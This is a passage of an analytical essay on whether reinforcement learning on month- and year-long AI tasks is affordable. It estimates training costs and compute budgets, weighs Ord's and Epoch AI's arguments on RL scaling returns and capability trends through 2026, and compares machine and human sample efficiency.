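| One month | 167 | $167 | $167,000 | $1.7 billion |
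| One year | 2,000 | $2,000 | $2 million | $20 billion |

The $1 figure is at the top of Greenblatt's range and a little below GPT-5's median of $1.29 for tasks of one to two hours. It also roughly fits the finding that agents cost 3% as much as people. If an engineer charges $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 at listed prices, or $1.20 for a company whose costs are a third of those prices.

Training costs $1,000 per hour of task length. Paying a person to solve each task once would add $100 per hour, or 10%, whatever the task's length.

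Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Change | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.7 billion | $20 billion |
| 100 episodes per task | $170 million | $2 billion |
| 10,000 episodes per task | $17 billion | $200 billion |
| 1,000 tasks | $170 million | $2 billion |
| $7.50 per one-hour episode | $12.5 billion | $150 billion |
| Longer contexts: ten times the length costs 18 times as much | $6 billion | $134 billion |
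| Prices fall to an eighth | $210 million | $2.5 billion |

The effects of using fewer episodes and paying lower prices multiply. Training on year-long tasks would cost $1.5 trillion with 10,000 episodes per task at $7.50 per hour of task length, but $250 million with 100 episodes per task at an eighth of the price.

The number of episodes is the hardest input to estimate, and the example's 10 million may be far too many. Ten updates at R1-Zero's scale would cost about $860,000 on month-long tasks and $10 million on year-long ones. The 259,200 episodes that Pu and colleagues used would cost $43 million and $520 million respectively, and R1-Zero's full run of 5.3 million episodes would cost about $890 million and $11 billion. A company would pay less if it could train only on shorter tasks and rely on horizon generalization.

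Falling prices may help less than the last row of the table suggests. Epoch AI describes a rapid fall in the cost of a fixed level of capability, but a company usually wants to train its best model, which may be larger than last year's. The company gets the full saving only if a model that costs no more to run than today's can learn the longer tasks.

### What companies can afford

Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The month-long program in the example would cost about a sixth of that, and the year-long program would cost half of a year's spending at that rate. Under the example's assumptions, Premise 4 therefore fails for month-long tasks, at least as far as money is concerned. The case is less clear for year-long tasks, because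 training on them would compete for chips with research and paying customers.

Most research computation also goes to experiments, artificially generated data and models that are never released, rather than to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research computation in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% for its competitor Z.ai. These estimates have wide margins of error, but final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies.

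Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computation in 2026. If 9.6% of it went to final runs, that $1.8 billion would barely cover the month-long program and leave nothing for other final runs. A company could spend a larger share on final runs, but it would first need experiments to learn how to train on such long tasks. If the final run remained a tenth of the total, the whole effort would cost about $17 billion. The company could spend much less by experimenting on shorter tasks, provided the lessons carried over to longer ones.

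Companies could at first easily afford more reinforcement learning because they spent so little on it, but they no longer start from such a low base. Signal to Noise (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that spending on this stage was "small for all players". Kourabi and Patel estimated that post-training, which is all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, used around 5% as much computation as pretraining for the Chinese Qwen models and probably less than 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

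In February 2026 Cursor announced that it had built Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, starting from the same pretrained model. Post-training used more computation than pretraining had. Cursor specializes in coding, so this ratio may not be typical. The newsletter Signal to Noise puts post-training at 80% of the computation used to train leading models, which would be about four times as much as pretraining, but this figure isn't from a company's account of its own model.

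When reinforcement learning uses 5% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds about 43% to the total. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Companies that have reached this point can lengthen their training tasks only as fast as their budgets grow or their costs per episode fall.

### Waiting for episodes to finish

One reader of Greenblatt's essay asked whether training for month-long work would require environments that run for a month. It would if the agent worked at human speed. If every update also had to wait for episodes from the latest version of the model, a developer could make only 12 updates a year. At 30 times human speed, the agent would finish a month of human work in about a day.

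| Task length | Successive updates a year at human speed | At 30 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 | About 365 |
| One year | 1 | 30 |

Ten updates have sometimes been enough for a strong gain, and would take ten months at human speed or ten days at the faster rate. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take 28 years even at the faster rate. A company can spend more money to run more episodes per update, which makes each update less noisy. This reduces the number of updates it needs, but only until noise is no longer the main limit.

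It is unclear whether an agent could do month-long work at 30 times human speed. At 100 tokens a second, writing the 110 million tokens that Ord's guess implies for a month-long task takes about 13 days, which allows fewer than 30 updates a year. Finishing in a day would require almost 1,300 tokens a second. The 13-day estimate is probably too pessimistic, since METR finds that agents usually work much faster than people. Many of the tokens are also files and test results that the agent reads, which is faster than writing. Several agents could also share the work if the project can be split up.

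According to Kourabi and Patel, updating the model while slow episodes are still running can double the number of updates in a given time. Chen and colleagues let episodes fall up to 16 updates behind the current model in two of their experiments. Allowing the same lag on month-long tasks at human speed would raise the number of updates from 12 a year to about 190.

Episodes that fall too far behind make training worse, however, and long projects can also span several versions of the model. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues paused slow episodes and resumed them after updating the model, so the new version had to continue from half-finished edits left by an older one. They suspect that this contributed to the model's low success rate. A month-long episode could pass through hundreds of versions unless the company updated its model less often.

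Speeding up the model also doesn't shorten the parts of a task that happen outside it. Programming suits fast training because tests usually run in seconds or minutes, but an agent learning to manage employees or negotiate a contract has to wait for people to reply. One learning to launch products has to wait to see whether customers buy them. AI research falls in between, since an agent can test many ideas on small models in hours, but a large training run may take months.

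Simulations can remove some of the waiting. Another AI can play the part of a colleague and answer at once, though a model might learn habits that work only on simulated colleagues. A company can replay years of market prices in minutes, but old prices can't show how the market would have reacted to the agent's own trades.

Laboratory science is harder to simulate. Kourabi and Patel write that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and many take days. One $500 experiment in each of the worked example's 10 million episodes would add $5 billion, three times the computing cost of month-long tasks. Companies such as Periodic Labs plan to test ideas in simulators first and save physical experiments for the most promising. Graders can also reward sound intermediate steps before the results come in. But if a project's success depends on how patients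 do after a year of treatment, the final grade takes at least a year, however fast the model works.

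## How far more reinforcement learning compute has raised capability

A company can justify an expensive training run if the resulting model is much better. Premise 4, that long-horizon training costs more than budgets allow, therefore depends on the returns to reinforcement learning as well as its price. Ord's calculation of bits per episode suggests the returns should be poor. His second argument uses charts of how OpenAI's models improved.

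### Reading OpenAI's charts

More computation can improve a reasoning model if it is used for reinforcement learning or to let the finished model reason for longer on each question, which researchers call inference scaling. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a graph for each method. Both graphs plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against computation on a logarithmic scale, and both cover roughly a 100-fold increase in computation.

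In October 2025 Ord compared how much o1's score rose with more inference and with more reinforcement learning. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or about half as much per tenfold increase. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore take twice as many tenfold increases, or about 10,000 times more compute.

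A later OpenAI chart covers the training of both o1 and its successor o3. Over four tenfold increases in compute, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. The figure of 10,000 is rounded up, since a straight line through the o1 scores gives about 4,300 and one through the o3 scores gives about 7,400, both still far more than 100.

Ord also compared whole models. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. That fits the ratio of slopes because, on a logarithmic scale, a threefold increase is about half of a tenfold one. On two other benchmarks, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, but the comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not published the figure.

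### From a test score to a GPT-sized jump

Ord then asked how much reinforcement learning would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. His estimate has three steps:

1. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining computation.
2. Two earlier studies estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference to match the gain from 100 times more training.
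3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference. A factor of 1,000 is three tenfold increases, so reinforcement learning needs six, or a factor of 1,000,000.

The second step is doubtful because both studies predate reasoning models, and one of them was about board games. The third assumes that a slope measured mainly on one mathematics competition applies to everything that a new GPT generation does better. The result is also very sensitive to that slope:

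| Slope of reinforcement learning relative to inference | Increase in reinforcement learning for a GPT-sized jump |
|---|---|
| Half as steep (Ord's reading) | 1,000,000 times |
| Three-quarters as steep | 10,000 times |
| Equally steep | 1,000 times |

Doubling the slope thus makes the jump 1,000 times cheaper, though still more expensive than the 100-fold increase in pretraining.

### Why the early gains were nearly free

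In Ord's example of a cheap early increase in reinforcement learning compute, going from o1 to o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. The next two rows continue his example.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total training computation (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | From 1.01 to 1.1 | 9% |
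| From 10% to 100% | From 1.1 to 2 | 82% |
| From 100% to 1,000% | From 2 to 11 | 5.5-fold |

In the first row, the company spends 9% more on training and gets the same improvement as it would from tripling the number of reasoning tokens, which would triple the cost of every answer. In the last row, that improvement costs 4.5 times as much as all previous training, and each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total training cost by almost ten.

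A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning compute had by then grown about a millionfold, while total training compute had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4 with five data centers, each containing 200,000 chips. Training would then use as much electricity as the world uses in five years.

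Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point, so in his October essay he expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. A revised version from November, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for a 10-fold or 100-fold increase and "another jump or two" in reasoning ability.

### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026 Epoch AI accepted part of this argument. It agreed that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference is often a better use of compute than extra reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. But it pointed out that training also lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that they previously could not do with any amount of inference. Comparing slopes on a test that a model can already partly solve misses this benefit.

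It also objected that Ord had read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's revised paper partly answers this with a version of the o1 chart that labels relative compute and confirms that both graphs span a factor of 100. The labels do not give absolute amounts, and there are still only a few points.

Epoch AI gave more weight to the argument that better algorithms can make the slope steeper. In one published comparison, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. OpenAI had little reason to optimize reinforcement learning for o1 and o3 while it was such a small part of the total cost, so later methods are probably better. If the slope also doubled for the largest models, a GPT-sized jump in capability would take a 1,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute instead of the millionfold increase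 Ord estimated. However, the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3.

Ord expects longer reasoning to supply most future gains, which makes every use of a model more expensive. The reply's other argument is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly, by roughly 5- to 10-fold a year according to Epoch AI's estimate. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the cost of that score fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

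Epoch AI acknowledges that some of that fall may reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use. The trend also describes capabilities that a leading model already has. It implies that an AI system too expensive for most work at launch could become affordable within a year or two, which would shorten the wait between the first AGI and its widespread use. It is much less useful for predicting when the first AGI will arrive, because a company has to pay the full price to build it.

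### Training curves with computation on the axis

The comparison that Epoch AI cited comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance rises with reinforcement learning. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. Every 100 updates, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the average pass rate:

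pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the computation used so far, and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A hypothetical model might start at 20% and have a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and B at 1.

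| Computation (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | – |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

Extending a straight line through the middle of this curve would give another 16 points for the last tenfold increase. Ord says that OpenAI's straight lines are presumably also the middle of a larger S-curve. If so, extending them could overstate the returns.

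Khatri and colleagues tested their curve by fitting it to the first part of a run and predicting the rest. In the largest test, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the model's performance closely followed the prediction. The final method, ScaleRL, combined techniques that other researchers had already published.

The ceiling depended on the training method. Calculating the final layer's output with more numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% in one experiment, well beyond the error margin of about 2 points. Changing the formula that turns rewards into updates also raised it. Many other popular techniques mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling, and some methods that looked best with a small amount of compute fell behind with a larger amount.

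Two of their results matter especially for long tasks:

- **Longer episodes.** Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. A company that judged longer episodes by their early returns would underestimate them.
- **Larger models.** A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. It had cost more to pretrain, however, so the saving in total computation was smaller.

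These experiments support Epoch AI's view that Ord's slope is not fixed. They also show that adding compute to the same method eventually stops raising capability, so companies need better methods or larger models as well as more chips.

The curves predict performance on new problems from the same collection. Khatri and colleagues found that their method worked on a mix of mathematics and programming problems, but every episode was short compared with a day of software work. They left agents that act over many turns to future work.

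### How far the curves can be trusted

Other experiments have found steady gains on a logarithmic scale. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained 54 models on 50,000 mathematics problems. For models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, errors on similar problems fell roughly in a straight line on this scale as compute or data increased.

Extending such lines is risky. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 updates of two training runs. Both fitted almost perfectly, so the data could not have shown which one each run would follow. When training continued to 350 updates, almost doubling the total computation, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one also trained on programming leveled off and followed the S-curve. Ord's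 estimate for a GPT-sized jump takes a line measured over about four tenfold increases in compute and extends it by another six.

Cheng and colleagues also found that gains on one subject poorly predict gains on others. Their predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. When they trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. A rising curve of AIME scores is therefore weak evidence of progress toward AGI.

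The returns to reinforcement learning compute also depend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study pretraining and reinforcement learning together, because they could train many small models from scratch and check every move. They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out lines of play, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with more pretraining did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning and gained more from each tenfold increase in it. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

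In the chess experiments, the best share of the compute budget to give reinforcement learning rose slowly as the budget grew. The fitted formula puts that share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Ord's calculation of a millionfold increase is for scaling reinforcement learning alone, which is a useful test of its returns but a poor description of how a company would spend its money. Capability rises faster with compute when the base model is improved at the same time.

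Few leading companies publish training curves, but Meta published one in *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026). The model's success rate on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and its accuracy on tasks it had not seen in training also rose smoothly. The share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts increased too, whereas in the chess experiments it stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

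Meta's chart shows that a large company could still get steady gains in 2026, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over how much computation those gains require, because its horizontal axis counts only updates. Meta also penalized long reasoning, which made the model's answers shorter for part of the training and longer again afterward, so the computation per update probably changed.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

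Five months before Ord's essay, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* made a similar argument from the growth of training compute. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly covers only the reinforcement learning stage. Compute for this stage could keep growing that fast only while it was a small part of the total used in training. Once it caught up with the largest training runs, it could grow only as fast as they did, about fourfold a year.

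Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, or about 170 times as much. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in about nine months. This led to the forecast that it would catch up "perhaps within a year" and that progress in reasoning models might then slow down.

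The starting point was uncertain because o1 and o3 may have used much more compute than R1. Epoch AI also said growth might stop earlier for reasons such as a shortage of suitable problems. But it noted that better data or algorithms might keep progress fast even after growth in compute slowed.

The prediction about compute seems to have been roughly right, at least for some companies. xAI's chart suggested that, within two months of the prediction, Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Cursor's coding model had passed that point by February 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published comparable figures.

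If growth in reinforcement learning compute slowed from tenfold every four months to fourfold a year, each tenfold increase would take about 20 months. Capability gains that came only from extra compute would arrive about a fifth as fast.

### The record through November 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one way to check whether progress slowed. Epoch AI builds it by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. All but the last two scores below are from the index's data of September 1, 2026. The September score is from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and the November score is from Epoch AI (November 2026), in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*.

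| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The record score shows no sign of slowing down. It rose about 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and about 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released through June 2026, implied a score of about 168 in early November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that interval.

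Part of the latest rise may come from changes to the index, since Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in the November edition. Claude Fable 5.2's 5-point lead within one edition still equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

The index rose by 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, as much as it had in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. So far, this does not support what one commenter on *METR Time Horizons* suggested in early 2026, that progress was entering a slower period because companies could no longer easily multiply their reinforcement learning compute by 10 or 100.

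Epoch AI's explicitly uncertain suggestion that progress might slow has therefore not come true. Ord's prediction is harder to judge because he forecast that reinforcement learning would stop providing gains for little compute, and he expected most later gains to come from longer reasoning. If the leading companies still had room in late 2025 to increase reinforcement learning compute 10- or 100-fold, as he thought possible, the record through 2026 would also be too early to test his prediction. The record does show that poor returns to reinforcement learning have not yet held back AI progress as a whole.

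### Why nobody outside the companies can divide the credit

Reinforcement learning clearly contributed to the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and GPT-5. If so, 18 months of improvement came from post-training and the longer reasoning it made possible.

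But reinforcement learning alone does not explain the timing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that several models without this training were already on the faster trend. On the index, the record among models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning barely moved between March 2023 and April 2024, then rose by about 10 points over the next 11 months.

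A rough calculation suggests that extra reinforcement learning compute was not the main cause of later progress either. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 came with a gain of 4.4 points on the index. Claude Fable 5 scored 12.5 points higher than GPT-5. At 4.4 points per tenfold increase, that gain would have required about 700 times as much reinforcement learning within ten months, which is implausible for companies whose reinforcement learning was already close to the size of pretraining. The margins of error on the o1 and o3 scores could change the factor of 700 greatly. Even so, better training methods, better data, stronger base models or longer reasoning probably supplied much of the gain.

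Companies usually change several of these at once. Meta said that for Muse Spark 1.2 it had greatly increased training compute on coding tasks and made its training environments more diverse (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). The model scored less than a point higher on the index than Muse Spark 1.1, released only a month earlier. That difference is well within the margin of error, and nobody outside Meta can tell which change had more effect.

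Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the progress since 2025 came from reinforcement learning, larger base models, better data or longer inference. A company could find out more by giving copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning, then testing them with the same number of reasoning tokens. But in the small models that Shen and colleagues trained, better pretraining increased the gain from each unit of reinforcement learning. If large models behave the same way, even this experiment would not give a fixed share for each cause.

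## How much sample efficiency could improve, and what a gain is worth in years

Premise 5 is that sample efficiency will improve too slowly to make long-horizon training affordable. People learn from far less data than AI models do, so there is a lot of room for improvement. It is harder to predict how fast models will improve, because nobody has published a measure of progress in reinforcement learning on long tasks.

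### How much less data people need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, assuming they hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens uses roughly 50,000 times as much language, and training one on 100 trillion uses 500,000 times as much.

Individual skills show a similar gap. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager learning to drive, even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times. Companies also hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and grading criteria.

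Part of the explanation may be that brains are bigger. Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. He tested this explanation with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models of many sizes in 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The fitted exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. In a model that makes the best use of its computation, that term is β/α, or 0.82, times the size of the data term. With unlimited parameters it disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its size before the loss gets any worse:

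reduction in data = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

Patel puts this at a factor of about ten. Giving a model 20 times as many parameters, which would make it roughly the size of the brain by his figures, would reduce the data it needs by a factor of only about 4.5. He concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

However, the calculation starts from a model that balances size against data, and most commercial models don't. Companies train small models on more tokens than the balanced amount because small models are cheaper to run, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that companies use up to 100 times the balanced number of tokens per parameter. At 100 times, the same formula gives a reduction of about 200 times. People would still be 250 to 2,500 times more efficient, so Patel's conclusion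 still holds, though the gap is much smaller.

Both results extrapolate the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to. Loss is also a poor measure for comparing models with people. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, even the tiny GPT-2 appears to predict text better than a person can, yet people are far better at most real work. The formula therefore can't show how much data a model would need to match a person's skills.

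### Whether the comparison is fair

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post, argues that most of the gap comes from unequal comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours already knows how objects move and how other people behave, while researchers often train networks from scratch. The post describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than 20 without the usual visual cues. Removing most of these cues had little effect on a reinforcement learning agent playing a smaller version, because the agent had never relied on them.

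The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the gap remains even when the learner gets the same prior experience. He argued that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, companies would have used it, because it would be much easier than what they do now. The post's author was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero's successor could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The author thinks self-driving systems need so much data partly because they have to run on a small computer in the car. A Tesla's computer has room for about 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses.

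Patel answers the argument from prior learning by saying that models stay inefficient after pretraining, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. Comparing a pretrained model with an educated person is more relevant here, because long-horizon training starts from a model that already knows a great deal.

People learn from their senses as well as from words. The post estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel's estimate of all sensory input up to adulthood is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The total depends on how one counts repetitive input, such as the view of someone sitting in front of a screen.

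The better evidence comes from people born blind. They are about as capable as anyone else except where sight is directly relevant, even though Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data. Sensory data therefore can't account for much of the gap in general ability.

Evolution might have done some of the training in advance, but the human genome is too small to contain a trained network the size of a leading model. Its 3 billion or so base pairs hold less than a gigabyte, while Patel notes that the parameters of leading models take up terabytes. The genome could contain a good learning rule, or rewards that direct learning, such as curiosity. Researchers have already copied some of these. Agents rewarded for finding new situations beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a common benchmark. According to the post, more finely tuned rewards took hundreds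 of millions of years to evolve and might take a lot of computation to rediscover.

The strongest recent evidence against a large gap is that models can learn after training has finished. A language model can often pick up a new notation from one example in its prompt, but learning a complex skill through practice was harder. Epoch AI originally found that AI systems did not improve with repeated play on its *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, which uses a little-known card game that takes a person two to four hours to play through. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten playthroughs, almost as much as people.

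Ten playthroughs take a person 20 to 40 hours. Cotra once said she would be impressed by a model that learns a new game within hours after practicing on others, and this result is close to that. However, the result covers only one game, played in text. If the ability extends to real projects, a company would not need to train its models on every kind of long task, because they could learn the rest on the job.

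### Paying for sample efficiency with computation

The post predicts that familiar techniques will close most of the remaining gap, but usually by using more computation on each example. The simplest technique is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as training on fresh text, but the benefit fell quickly after that.

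*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how well models can learn from limited data when computation is unlimited. Its best method trained larger models on repeated data and combined the predictions of several models. At 200 million tokens, the projected limit of this method matched the standard approach while using 5.17 times less data. Patel thinks a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, so the experiment is unusually close to the human case. A fivefold gain is useful, but it is tiny compared with a gap of thousands of times.

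Larger gains are possible when a system can practice in a learned simulation. Dreamer 4, described in the forum post, learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practiced in that simulation and learned to collect diamonds without playing the real game. It substantially outperformed earlier methods that used 100 times as much data.

Byrnes doubts that this makes such systems more like people. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, he would still count all 40 million when comparing it with a person.

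In long-horizon training, using more computation per episode to reduce the number of episodes can be worthwhile because real episodes take so much computation. If learning more from each episode doubles the computation per episode but cuts the number of episodes tenfold, total computation falls fivefold. But if avoiding each real episode requires simulating ten full-length ones, and a simulated episode takes as much computation as a real one, the total rises.

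### How fast training has become more efficient

Patel and Han measured progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2025 by training small models with different combinations of old and new recipes and datasets. They chose a published model recipe and a public text dataset to represent each stage of progress. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest dataset consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newest were carefully filtered copies of much of the web. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks and calculated how much less computation models needed to reach the same score with the newer recipes and datasets.

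With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, which is less than the factor of 44 that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

The result supports Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). It also fits Patel's doubt that models have become much better learners. Filtering out useless text lets a model learn more per token, but it doesn't change how the model learns, so each new skill would still need its own good data.

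Most earlier estimates of progress were higher. Anson Ho reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They include a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given result in pretraining falls threefold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists three estimates, all between roughly threefold and fourfold.

Scale probably explains part of the difference. The largest training runs use over ten million times as much computation as Patel and Han's, and some inventions help more at larger scales. In an experiment that Ho describes, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Patel and Han also left out text written by experts or by other models, and improvements that make models cheaper to run.

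The highest estimate is for catching up with a capability that another model already has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the minimum computation used to reach a given score has fallen. A later model can learn from an earlier one's output, so this rate is a poor guide to how quickly a company can reach a capability for the first time.

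There is a direct but old measurement of how quickly reinforcement learning has become more sample-efficient. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used published training curves to compare how much play different algorithms needed to reach the same scores. On Atari games, the play needed to reach a given score halved every 10 to 18 months. Progress was uneven and nearly stopped in 2016.

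| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times (1.49 to 1.65) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 60 times |
| Dorner | Amount of play needed on Atari games | 1.6 to 2.3 times |

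None of these estimates covers reinforcement learning on long tasks. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and they point out that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. The threefold estimate also excludes reinforcement learning. Ho explains that companies publish too little about the computation they use after pretraining to establish a reliable trend, so his own figure of ten is partly a judgment. Dorner's agents learned short games from scratch, whereas language models start with a great deal of knowledge.

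Greenblatt nevertheless thinks AI companies have probably made substantial gains in reinforcement learning that they have not published. His main reason is that reinforcement learning has been producing large improvements, so companies have a strong incentive to make it more efficient. Some improvements to pretraining, such as better model designs, should also carry over. He expects smarter base models to learn from fewer attempts, and training in one field to make it easier to learn another. Many papers also report better algorithms, though he doesn't fully trust them. He concedes that the public evidence isn't great. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much better than its predecessor, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better reinforcement learning.

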